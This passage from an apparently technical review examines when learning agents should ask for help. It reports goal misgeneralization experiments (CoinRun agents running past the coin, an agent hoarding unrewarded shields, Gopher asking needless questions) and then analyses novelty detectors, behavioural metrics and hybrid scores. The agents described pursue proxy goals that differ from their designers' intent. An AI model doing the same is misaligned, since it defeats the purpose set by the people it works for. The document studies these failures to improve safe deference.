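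Another game shows that this can happen even when nothing external changes the surroundings. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters. It could also collect shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In 200-step tests, the agent often got rid of the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training contained the information it needed, since it had eaten apples and had never earned anything for a shield. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved correctly.

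### Wrong goals under an exact metric

Another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes shows that even an exact behavioural metric can fail completely to expose the mistake, although the reward in these examples is right. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. When the red line was not on the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

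Suppose the designers want lines of any colour, and touching the gem has no effect. The line's colour and the gem's presence then don't affect the reward, so the bisimulation metric gives them no weight, and the new maze gets the same score as it would with a yellow line and no gem. The same moves do earn the same reward in both mazes. But the agent chooses its moves from the image, and colour strongly affects those choices, so a feature with no effect on the reward can still send the agent to the wrong place.

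CoinRun is less clear-cut, because the coin's position does affect the reward. If the agent stands next to a coin in the middle of a level, one step forward earns a reward of 10. In the same level with the coin at the end, that step earns nothing, so the bisimulation distance between the two states is at least 10. However, the store also contains states in which the agent stood next to the coin at the end of a level, where a step forward earned 10. The distance from the mid-level coin state to the nearest of those may be much smaller.

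The policy-dependent metric can miss the problem altogether. If the agent is certain to run past the coin and never return, it earns nothing from then on. Like the robot at the bottom of the stairwell, it is then at distance 0 from any finished episode in the store, so its state counts as familiar just as it is about to make its mistake.

These calculations use the true rewards in the new level, which a learned encoder doesn't have. In training, the agent got its reward when it reached the coin and the end of the level at the same time, so an encoder that represents the distance to the end wall fits the training rewards as well as one that represents the distance to the coin. If training produced an encoder that represents the distance to the wall, moving the coin doesn't change the representation.

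There is some evidence that reward-trained networks do learn the location. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. They found that in CoinRun the critic, unlike the actor, had learned a stand-in based on location. A distance built from this critic's estimates would reflect that stand-in, which differs from the one behind the agent's actions.

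### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent can avoid the consequences of a wrong goal by asking for help. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm) and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played the random-coin levels. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one step. Each experiment covered 1,000 randomly generated levels, and the researchers compared methods at equal request rates.

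#### Triggers based on the agent's actions

Five triggers measured how unsure the agent was of its next move. One used the probability of the most likely action, and another used the probability of the action the agent chose. Two used the raw network outputs behind those probabilities, and the fifth used entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over many actions. With each of the five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the results did not differ significantly between triggers.

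But the agent asked for help too late. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had failed to end. In a game, the expert can still guide it back, but in a setting where mistakes cause irreversible harm, the harm would already be done.

The timing is consistent with the agent having learned a stand-in for the intended goal, because an agent whose goal is to go right would not be expected to show uncertainty until it can go no further.

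#### Triggers based on what the agent sees

Trinh and colleagues next used Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to place familiar inputs inside the smallest possible sphere. An input's novelty score is its distance from the sphere's centre. One version received the raw game image, and the other received the agent's features from the last layer before its output.

The version that used the agent's features clearly beat the action-based triggers, but the version that used raw images barely did, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. A generic score could miss a small vase for the same reason.

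The researchers then tried asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This did significantly better than the action-based triggers and about as well as Deep SVDD. The agent's features had seemed to help, but requests based on them did not correlate with the coin's appearance and were spread over the whole level, as random requests are.

Random requests can work well here because the agent has several chances to ask in time. Suppose one expert action at any point during the ten steps around the coin is enough to put the agent on course. An agent that asks in 20% of steps will then ask in time with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only one particular step matters, the probability is 20%. Random asking is therefore a strong baseline in games like this, but it would protect much less well against a mistake that takes a single step.

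#### Help policies trained on the test levels

Trinh and colleagues trained two help policies on the random-coin levels, with the expert available, to see how much better an agent could do. An engineer couldn't do this in practice, because the agent is meant to ask for help in surroundings nobody has prepared for. Both policies far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone.

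The help policy that received raw images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it, mainly near ledges. Many coins in these levels were on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a policy with no information about the coin's location.

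Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, which would explain why no score based on them could respond to it. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Ledges might have been easier for the second help policy to use than a faint trace of the coin, and the researchers don't report a direct test of whether the coin's position could be read from the features.

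Other CoinRun agents seem to have reacted to the coin a little. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would get it by accident, and their agents got it slightly more often than that. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. So the features may contain some information about the coin, but too little to be useful in a score.

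#### What carries over to behavioural metrics

The features in this experiment came from PPO, not from a behavioural metric. PPO trains a network to choose rewarding actions and estimate future reward. It never compares pairs of states or trains their representations to match a target distance. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a behavioural score would respond to the coin.

The likely cause of the failure would also apply to an encoder trained on a behavioural metric. The training levels gave no reason to represent the coin separately from the end of the level, and the encoder would learn from the same levels and rewards. It might still do better if, for example, the method also includes self-prediction, since the encoder may then keep track of a coin because it appears in the next image too. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with such an encoder, although it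 would require changing only one part of the original design.

Deep SVDD and the first help policy both received raw images that showed the coin, but only the help policy asked for help when the coin appeared. It had learned from reward in the test levels that the coin was important. Keeping the coin in the input makes a good trigger possible, but it gives the score no information about which visible changes matter.

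### A larger benchmark

In February 2025, Danesh and colleagues extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments: three small gridworlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each environment, a novice that has mastered the training tasks faces new tasks and can hand control to an expert. The figures here come from the February version. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *YRC-Bench*, short for learning to yield and request control.

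No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random did surprisingly well again, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Action-based triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the result in CoinRun with a moved coin. The team ran Deep SVDD with its default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

Danesh and colleagues also trained help policies on the test tasks. In 15 environments, policies that received raw observations did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that the problem with reward-trained features isn't limited to one game. The advantage was smaller in the gridworlds, where the observations are simple and the novice's features already include most of the relevant information.

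Reward-trained features worked well in LavaGap, a gridworld where the novice has to get past a strip of deadly lava and the test grid is larger than the training grid. A Deep SVDD score built from the novice's features and action probabilities performed nearly as well as the best help policy. Unlike the designer's reward in Lavaland, the training reward here already penalised lava, because a dead agent never reaches the goal. Training therefore encouraged the novice to represent lava.

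The benchmark gives weaker evidence about wrong goals than about weak skills, because most test tasks are harder or less familiar versions of the training tasks, with larger grids, tougher game settings or new shapes and colours. Its version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels and doesn't deliberately separate the coin from the end of the level, so a novice that fails there may simply lack the skill to succeed.

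The same applies to how Danesh and colleagues choose thresholds. No expert is available during training, so they train a weaker copy of the novice and let the real novice act as its expert on the training tasks. They pick the threshold that works best for this pair. Methods that used this procedure came first in 14 of the 19 environments. But the weaker copy fails because it has had too little practice, and a threshold that detects its hesitation may not detect an agent that runs confidently past the coin.

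Asking for help can become the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values. In each example, the model asked the user for both values and then gave the answer. It handled new problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when a problem had none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example included questions, so the model had learned to ask at least one, whether or not it needed the answer.

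## What training data and reward cannot decide

Better encoders and thresholds might remove many of these errors. Some would remain however good the method, because neither the training data nor the reward contains the information needed to tell a hazard from a distractor.

### Two buildings, one training history

The following argument for such a limit has close published relatives but does not itself come from a published paper.

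The corridor robot could train in two buildings, with exactly the same images, actions and rewards in both, and never meet a vase. A vase could then appear in the shortcut of each building, with identical camera images. In one building somebody has put the vase out with the rubbish and nobody minds if it breaks, but in the other it is an heirloom. Breaking it doesn't slow the robot or change its reward in either building.

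1. A novelty score is a calculation from the training data, the reward and what the robot has observed so far.
2. All of these are the same in both buildings, so the score is the same too.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the robot asks for help in both buildings. Where the vase is rubbish, that is a false alarm.
4. If the score stays below the threshold, the robot breaks both vases. Where the vase is an heirloom, that is a miss.

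Asking at random doesn't help. A robot that asks with probability p raises a false alarm over the rubbish with probability p and misses the heirloom with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. This is true whether the score is generic, behavioural or a combination.

An engineer can still choose which error to risk. Suppose breaking an heirloom is 50 times as bad as making a needless request. Asking is then better whenever the chance that the vase is valuable exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. But the engineer has to get both that ratio and that chance from somewhere other than the training data and the reward.

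### Ways out of the argument

The argument works only if the two buildings agree in everything the score can use. Each way out gives up part of that agreement.

| Assumption | Way out | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The vase is new | Train where vases already appear, with evidence of their value, as Trinh and colleagues did with moved coins | Engineers rarely have the new surroundings in advance |
| The reward does not count the vase | Add a penalty for breakage | Somebody has to think of vases first |
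| Breaking it does not affect later reward | Wait for performance to drop, as Farid and colleagues' detector does | The damage comes before the alarm |
| The observations are identical | Add a sensor, such as Kim and colleagues' infrared camera | The sensor has to register the difference that matters |
| No outside knowledge enters | Use human labels, a pretrained model or the owner's answer | It covers only what people have labelled, written about or explained |

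The vase's newness matters less than it may seem, because the data would still be identical if vases had stood in both shortcuts throughout training and broken without consequence. Newness only guarantees that the data contain no clue to the vase's value, such as a recording of people stepping carefully around it.

The assumption about later reward is needed because the exact behavioural metric uses the environment's true rewards, not just the training data. That metric could distinguish a sticky patch of floor that delays the parcel from a dry patch that looks identical, but not the heirloom from the rubbish. A score learned from data would also fail to distinguish the two patches, at least until the robot drove onto the sticky one.

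If the vase turns out to be rubbish, asking the owner was one false alarm, but the agent may be able to apply the answer to many later cases. This is how the agent that Plaut and colleagues describe comes to ask less often.

The argument shows what can happen, but not how often. In real buildings, heirlooms tend to stand on plinths and rubbish next to bins, so the images usually differ. A trigger could use those differences, but only with outside knowledge of what plinths and bins mean.

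Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved a related limit for detectors of unfamiliar classes. They showed that no method that learns only from familiar examples can, in general, approach the best achievable detector whatever the novel examples turn out to be. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or novel. Detection does become learnable under some conditions, for example when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. The two vases don't meet that condition because they look exactly alike.

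### The label blindness theorem

Other related published work concerns what information an encoder keeps. It uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures in bits how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Suppose a lamp is red or green with equal probability, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its colour. A switch that always matches the colour carries 1 bit about it, one that matches 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one with no connection to the lamp carries 0 bits.

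Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, considered an input x made of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder trained for a task y₁ that depends only on x₁. They require the representation z to be sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the input that helps with the task. Among sufficient representations, they assume that training finds one that minimises

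I(x; z) − β · I(z; y₁)

The first term is the amount of information kept about the input, the second is the amount useful for the task, and β sets the balance between them. By the theorem, I(x₂; z) = 0, so the representation carries no information about any label that depends only on x₂.

The proof compares sufficient representations, which all carry the same information about the task. The second term is therefore the same for each, and the best representation is the one that keeps the least information. Suppose the task requires 1 bit, whether the robot is near the goal, and the presence of a vase is a separate 1-bit fact. A representation that keeps both facts has 2 bits but does no better at the task than one that keeps only the first, which has 1. A representation that keeps only the vase fact also has 1 bit, but it isn't sufficient for the task.

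A detector can be unreliable even when its representation keeps some information about the label. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for any guess based on limited information. If two labels are equally likely and the representation carries only 0.1 bits about them, any detector that uses it will be wrong at least 32% of the time.

If the task is to predict reward, x₂ can include both posters and vases, and the theorem reaches much the same conclusion as the collapse proof for behavioural metrics. But the theorem requires x₁ and x₂ to be statistically independent, while the collapse proof, which concerns exact distances, does not. If vases stood only near windows, for example, a representation of the robot's position would also carry some information about vases.

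The theorem is least informative about entirely new objects. Yang and colleagues extend it to training sets that include only some values of x₂, but training does not directly constrain how an encoder represents anything absent from its training data. The same is true of a learned behavioural metric.

### What generic encoders miss

The theorem by Yang and colleagues is about encoders trained without labels, not about reward. Engineers often use these encoders for generic scores, but they can also lose whatever their training objective doesn't require. One popular method, SimCLR, trains an encoder to give two altered copies of a picture similar representations. The alterations include random changes of colour, so training discourages the encoder from representing colour, even though colour may distinguish a warning light from an ordinary one.

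Yang and colleagues introduced the adjacent benchmark to test for such blindness in image classification. They held out a random quarter of the classes in a collection of pictures and used the rest as familiar data. The held-out classes looked much like the familiar ones because they were other expressions on similar faces, other car models or other dishes. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each detector rated a held-out picture as more novel than a familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

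| Detector | Facial expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a network trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, distance to nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Rotation prediction, distance to nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Error in filling in masked parts of the picture | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, a detector pretrained on captioned images | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

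The SimCLR detector was close to guessing on faces and cars, yet it ranked at least 98% of pairs correctly when the novel pictures came from an unrelated collection. A test with only unrelated pictures would not have shown the problem. SimCLR also did reasonably well when the classes within a collection looked very different, such as aeroplanes and dogs. Labels helped on the adjacent benchmark, but with the threshold loose enough to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the network trained with labels still accepted between 81% and 89% of the held-out ones.

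CLIPN did best on cars and food because it drew on outside knowledge from its pretraining data, where many captions named car models and dishes. But captions containing "angry" often accompanied pictures of something other than a face, such as a fist, and the version of CLIPN in the table did worse than guessing on expressions.

DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose image encoder, has a similar weakness. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, tested it on specialised collections such as tissue slides and satellite photographs. At the same kind of threshold, it let through 1% of pictures from other fields but 81% of pictures of a new class from the same field. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that training with labels on a single field can produce the reverse weakness, because keeping features that all the training pictures share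 does not help the network predict their labels.

A generic score is therefore incomplete. An encoder that easily distinguishes a corridor from a kitchen may barely respond to a crack in a gas pipe. Its blind spots come from its training objective, and the engineer who builds a robot with it may not know what they are.

### Too sensitive and too insensitive

Researchers had long known that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can change a classifier's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) focuses on the opposite error, in which a picture changes completely for a human viewer but the classifier's output stays the same.

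The researchers built a classifier that can also run backwards, turning its final numbers back into a picture. To classify a picture, it uses only 1,000 of those numbers, each a score for a different kind of object, and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another. If the scores came from a dog picture and the ignored numbers from a ship picture, the result would look like the ship but have exactly the dog's 1,000 scores. They produced similar failures in a standard network by searching for suitable pictures.

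A novelty score computed from those outputs would rate the ship as familiar as the dog. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to standard training, which does not reward a network for using more evidence about a label once it has enough. In a simpler task, a second classifier that used only the ignored numbers did not make the same mistake, so the network still contained the missing information. The researchers constructed these pictures deliberately, so the experiment shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

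Training a classifier to ignore tiny changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Tiny changes never alter its answer, but it also misses every change that should. A bisimulation metric fails in the same way when the reward is the same everywhere.

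Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect on handwritten digits. One classifier was proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the limit, and at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label for 88% of them. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited digits. In further tests, classifiers trained to withstand larger changes made more errors of this kind.

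Using knowledge of what doesn't matter helped to some extent. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits slightly, the classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than a classifier with no such training.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a distance that doesn't match human judgement. Under a distance that did match, every input would be closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With that distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

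The same proof applies to the labels "harmless" and "harmful". An engineer with a distance that always matched these labels would need only one example of each to recognise harm in every case. Choosing the distance is therefore part of deciding when the robot should ask, because a perfect distance would already determine the answer.

The digit experiments concern a classifier's decisions, but most novelty scores use internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust training had the opposite effect on representations, making it harder to find two inputs with different labels and nearly the same representation. So the experiments don't prove that every method of suppressing false alarms must increase misses.

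### How much real networks discard

The label blindness theorem assumes that training compresses the input as far as possible. In support, Yang and colleagues cite *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), which reported that networks spend most of their training on compression. In later experiments, one team found no compression phase in networks with a standard activation function, while another found that compression can occur with the same function if the input contains irrelevant information. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), the results for networks trained with labels are inconsistent.

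Mutual information itself is part of the difficulty. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that many networks without built-in randomness never strictly lose information, because they can encode it in arbitrarily small variations of the representation. Such an encoder would keep more than 0 bits about vases, but the variations might be far too small to affect a novelty score.

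Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether networks retain features that their task doesn't require. They made pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained networks to classify one of these features, and trained a simple decoder to read the other two from each network's representation. The decoder did worse than on an untrained network but better than chance, so training had suppressed the irrelevant features without removing them.

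In another experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. The networks represented one feature much more clearly than the other. In some layers, the less clear one was even harder to read than in an untrained network.

Only part of the loss comes from the training objective. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the variation in a layer's input a simple decoder can reconstruct from its output in nine image classifiers. Among the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, this share fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven networks, but only to 0.66 and 0.79 in the other two. Layers with random weights also lost information, and the effect of training varied between designs. An engineer therefore can't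 predict from the objective alone what an encoder will keep.

The variety of the training data also affects how much variation the representations keep. In six of the eight specialised collections in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, compression was so severe that almost all the remaining variation separated the classes. In the other two, rocks and household waste, pictures of the same class differed so much that the representations kept far more. Even where compression was severe, 28 of 30 runs still showed differences between novel and familiar pictures in the directions that training had suppressed, but these differences were too small for ordinary distance scores to use well.

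Deference depends less on whether the representation retains the information than on whether the information changes the score. Suppose neighbouring ordinary states are 0.1 apart and adding a vase shifts the representation by 0.01. A nearest-neighbour score would hardly change. A classifier trained on labelled pictures with and without vases might detect the shift easily, but somebody would first have to decide that vases were worth labelling.

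## Combining a generic and a behavioural score

A good generic score rises for both the new poster and the vase, while an exact behavioural score rises for neither. Engineers could combine the two into a hybrid score, a rule that uses both to decide whether to defer. Hybrid scores catch some dangers that a single score misses, but they are much less useful for telling posters from vases.

### Ways to combine two scores

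Most hybrids follow one of five rules.

- Weighted sum: put both scores on a common scale, add them with fixed weights, and ask for help if the total exceeds a threshold.
- Either: ask if at least one score exceeds its own threshold.
- Both: ask only if the two scores exceed their thresholds together.
- Two-stage filtering: ask if the first score is high, and otherwise let the second score decide. The outcome is the same as under the "either" rule, but the second score only has to work well on the states that the first lets through.
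- Combined p-values: convert each score into the share of held-out familiar states that scored at least as high, then merge the two shares into one.

The thresholds need adjusting when the rule changes. If each score exceeds its threshold in 5% of ordinary states, the agent can ask in up to 10% of them under the "either" rule. Setting each threshold at the 97.5th percentile keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

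### A worked example

In this invented example, a robot meets 900 ordinary states, 80 states with a new distractor and 20 with a new hazard. Without help, it would act well in the ordinary and distractor states and do harm in all 20 hazard states.

The generic score exceeds its threshold in 5% of the ordinary states, 90% of the distractor states and 90% of the hazard states. The behavioural score exceeds its threshold in 5%, 10% and 10%. An exact metric would give 0% for new distractors and for hazards that the reward doesn't penalise, so the 10% figures represent the imperfections of a learned encoder. If we also assume that the two scores are independent within each group, the "either" rule misses a hazard with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it catches 91% of the 20 hazard states, or about 18.

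| Rule | False alarms in ordinary states | False alarms over distractors | All false alarms | Hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic score alone | 45 | 72 | 117 | 18 |
| Behavioural score alone | 45 | 8 | 53 | 2 |
| Either | 88 | 73 | 161 | 18 |
| Both | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Generic high and behavioural low | 43 | 65 | 108 | 16 |

The "either" rule raises about 44 more false alarms than the generic score alone and catches almost no extra hazards. The "both" rule removes nearly all the false alarms, but the robot still does harm in 18 of the 20 hazard states.

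Some of these figures depend on the independence assumption. For example, if the same 45 ordinary states exceeded both thresholds, the "either" rule would cause about 118 false alarms instead of 161, but would still catch about 18 hazards.

### Distractors and hazards share a profile

Under every rule in the table, the robot raises about four false alarms over distractors for each hazard it catches, which matches the example's ratio of 80 distractors to 20 hazards. A distractor and a hazard are equally likely to produce any given pair of scores, typically a high generic score and a low behavioural one, so any rule that uses only the two scores must flag the same expected share of each group. This holds for any choice of weights or thresholds, and for a neural network that takes the two scores as input.

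An exact behavioural metric gives both the poster and the vase a score of 0. In the earlier example, the generic score was 8 for the large poster and 3 for the small vase. If the generic score has a weight of 0.6, the weighted sum is 4.8 for the poster and 1.8 for the vase, so the poster still ranks higher.

The camera image contains enough information to distinguish a poster from a vase, but both scores discard that information because each measures only how far a state is from familiar ones. This limit differs from the one in the example of the two buildings, where the camera images were identical.

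The argument depends on the shared profile, which real encoders may not produce exactly. An encoder trained on many posters but no vases may ignore new posters and still respond to a vase by chance. If the behavioural score exceeded its threshold in 60% of hazard states instead of 10%, the "both" rule would catch about 11 hazards, still with only 9 false alarms. That would improve on either score alone, but an engineer could not count on it without testing the encoder on hazards.

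### What a hybrid does gain

Combining the two scores helps with changes that look small but greatly affect the reward. Suppose the training reward subtracts 1 for a delivery to the wrong room, and a small label on today's parcel gives a new room number. The camera image barely changes, so the generic score stays low. But one step from the usual goal, rolling forward now gives a reward of -1 instead of 1. If the store contains only ordinary deliveries, the nearest stored state is a completed delivery, at distance 1, so an exact behavioural score would be 1 instead of its usual value near 0.

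Suppose the robot in the worked example also meets 20 states of this kind, of which the generic score flags 10% and the behavioural score flags 90%. Each score alone would catch 20 of the 40 dangerous states. The "either" rule would catch about 36.

A learned encoder may not achieve this, because it would have to represent the number on the label and associate an unfamiliar number with a different reward. The gain is also limited to dangers that already affect the training reward, so it doesn't extend to the vase.

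### Domain filtering

Hybrids that use two separately trained encoders have done well in image classification. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues examined classifiers trained on pictures from a single domain, such as slides of colon tissue. These classifiers can be surprisingly bad at detecting that a picture comes from a different domain.

#### Why the domain disappears

They divide each picture into class features, which determine its label, and domain features, which show what kind of picture it is, and assume that the two are independent. A network that distinguishes diseases in tissue slides gains nothing by recording that a picture is a tissue slide, because every training picture is one.

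They apply the reasoning of the label blindness theorem to this case and derive a theorem that full compression removes all information about the domain features. They call this domain feature collapse. For example, they suggest that a classifier might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignore the colour.

The caveats about the label blindness theorem apply here too. Yang and colleagues also note that poor detection doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a detector may use it badly. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the weakness exists than that missing information causes it.

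#### How the filter works

The remedy is a two-stage filter. The first stage uses DINOv2, the general-purpose image encoder, without further training. It measures the distance from a new picture to its 50th nearest neighbour among the training pictures, and rejects the picture if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same distance for the training pictures. The second stage applies an ordinary detector to the remaining pictures, using the representation of the network trained on the task.

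Yang and colleagues prefer this to averaging the two scores. The general encoder is good at recognising other domains but poor at recognising new classes within the same domain, where the task network is relatively better. In both cases, averaging would dilute the stronger score with the weaker one.

#### Results on 11 datasets

The team used 11 image collections: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite photographs, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each collection, they held out a random third of the classes as in-domain novelties and trained on the rest, repeating this with five different selections. The out-of-domain novelties included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

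They report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on what counts as a positive. *Domain Feature Collapse* doesn't state its choice, but its discussion of the filter's errors implies that novel pictures are the positives. On that reading, FPR@95 is the percentage of familiar pictures that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones, so lower is better.

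The table gives averages over ten of the collections, leaving out rocks. Every row uses a nearest-neighbour detector. ResNet is a standard image network, which the team trained further on each collection.

| Encoder | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without further training | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| ResNet trained on the task | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| ResNet trained on the task, with the filter | 64.3 | 2.5 |
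| DINOv2 trained on the task | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| DINOv2 trained on the task, with the filter | 65.2 | 3.2 |

Training DINOv2 on a single domain raised its error rate on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4% (the two DINOv2 rows without the filter). With the ResNet, the filter removed about nine tenths of the out-of-domain errors and had almost no effect on the in-domain ones. With the retrained DINOv2, it made in-domain detection slightly worse.

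The filter also worked on more similar domains. A detector called ReAct, applied to the colon-tissue network, had an error rate of 41% when the novel pictures were chest X-rays. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.4%.

#### The rock collection

The filter largely failed on rocks, reducing the ResNet's out-of-domain error rate only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The rock collection mixes close-ups of minerals with landscapes, and one picture in the marble class shows a kitchen countertop. Outliers like these raised the first-stage threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue and 1.08 for food. Many pictures from other domains fell below that threshold.

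Moving the threshold from the 99th to the 98th percentile reduced the error rate to 27.9%, but a lower percentile also makes the filter reject more familiar pictures. A robot's store could cause the same problem if it held a small share of very unusual states, such as images from a camera knocked sideways.

#### Harmless novelty

Every novel picture in these tests belongs to a class the network doesn't know, so a detector should reject all of them. The tests don't deliberately include harmless novelties, such as slides of a familiar disease prepared with a different stain. They therefore show that a generic score can restore sensitivity that training on a task removed, but they don't measure how many false alarms distractors would then cause.

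For the corridor robot, the filter would work like the "either" rule. The first stage would stop the robot for any poster that looked new enough, and a behavioural score in the second stage could not cancel the request.

### When two scores share the same blind spot

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful about hybrids in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They point out that a distance between representations measures whether an input has unusual features, and that a confidence score measures whether a classifier is uncertain which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about a picture of two familiar objects, and can confidently label an unknown animal as a known one.

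Combining the scores would solve this if each reliably caught what the other missed. Li and colleagues tested this by putting a distance score and a confidence score on a common scale and adding them. For some networks, the sum was better than either score at detecting pictures of textures. It had no clear advantage on two other collections, one of plants and animals and one of new everyday classes. A more sophisticated hybrid, ViM, didn't consistently beat the single scores either.

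Their explanation is that a classifier computes its confidence from the same features that the distance score uses, so both scores fail when a novel picture and a familiar one have indistinguishable features. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance score to detect dogs. Dogs and cats overlapped so much in the representation that the score ranked 54% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing.

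They estimated how much of the problem no distance rule could fix by training a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel pictures, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect ranking on the hardest collection. A more flexible classifier might do better, but this result suggests that larger encoders alone will not remove the blind spot.

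This objection applies only partly to domain filtering because its two stages use different encoders, so the general encoder can retain information that the task network has lost. A generic score and a behavioural score would have the same advantage if engineers trained their encoders separately, but not if they computed both scores from the agent's own features.

A second objection to both designs is that the features a score should use depend on which novelties will matter. Li and colleagues found that ignoring irrelevant features improved a distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed examples of the novel pictures to know which features to ignore. The best features for detecting one collection made the score worse at detecting others. An engineer who wants a hybrid to respond to vases and ignore posters faces the same difficulty.

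### Combining p-values and other scores

Statisticians have long had methods for merging the results of several tests, and two 2024 papers applied such ideas to novelty detection. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) first converts each score into a p-value, the share of familiar inputs that look at least as unusual as the input being tested. A p-value of 0.01, for example, means that 1% of familiar inputs score at least as high. This conversion puts all the scores on the same scale.

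Their main method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, multiplies the p-values together. For two independent scores with p-values p₁ and p₂, the combined p-value is

p = p₁p₂ · (1 − ln(p₁p₂))

Suppose both the poster and the vase have a generic p-value of 0.01. An exact behavioural score is 0 for each, and every familiar state scores at least 0, so the behavioural p-value is 1. The combined value is 0.01 × (1 + 4.6), or about 0.056. With a threshold of 0.05, the generic score alone would have triggered a request for both, but the combination triggers none, so adding the behavioural score removes the useful alarm for the vase as well as the false alarm for the poster.

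Using the smallest p-value corresponds to the "either" rule, and using the largest corresponds to the "both" rule. The smallest is 0.01 and the largest is 1 for both the poster and the vase, so these rules also treat them alike.

Fisher's formula overstates the evidence when the scores are correlated. If two scores always agreed and both had a p-value of 0.05, the formula would give about 0.017, even though the second score added no information. Dadalto and colleagues use a standard correction that adjusts the reference distribution to the correlation measured on familiar data. The correction makes the false-alarm rate more accurate but doesn't change which inputs rank as most unusual.

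They combined 14 detectors for a network trained on ImageNet and tested them on eight collections of new classes. Fisher's method ranked 89.8% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 88.4% for the best single detector. Taking the smallest p-value achieved 88.5%, and the largest 86.5%. The more useful gain was consistency. Fisher's method was among the top four on every collection, while several single detectors did very well on some and badly on others.

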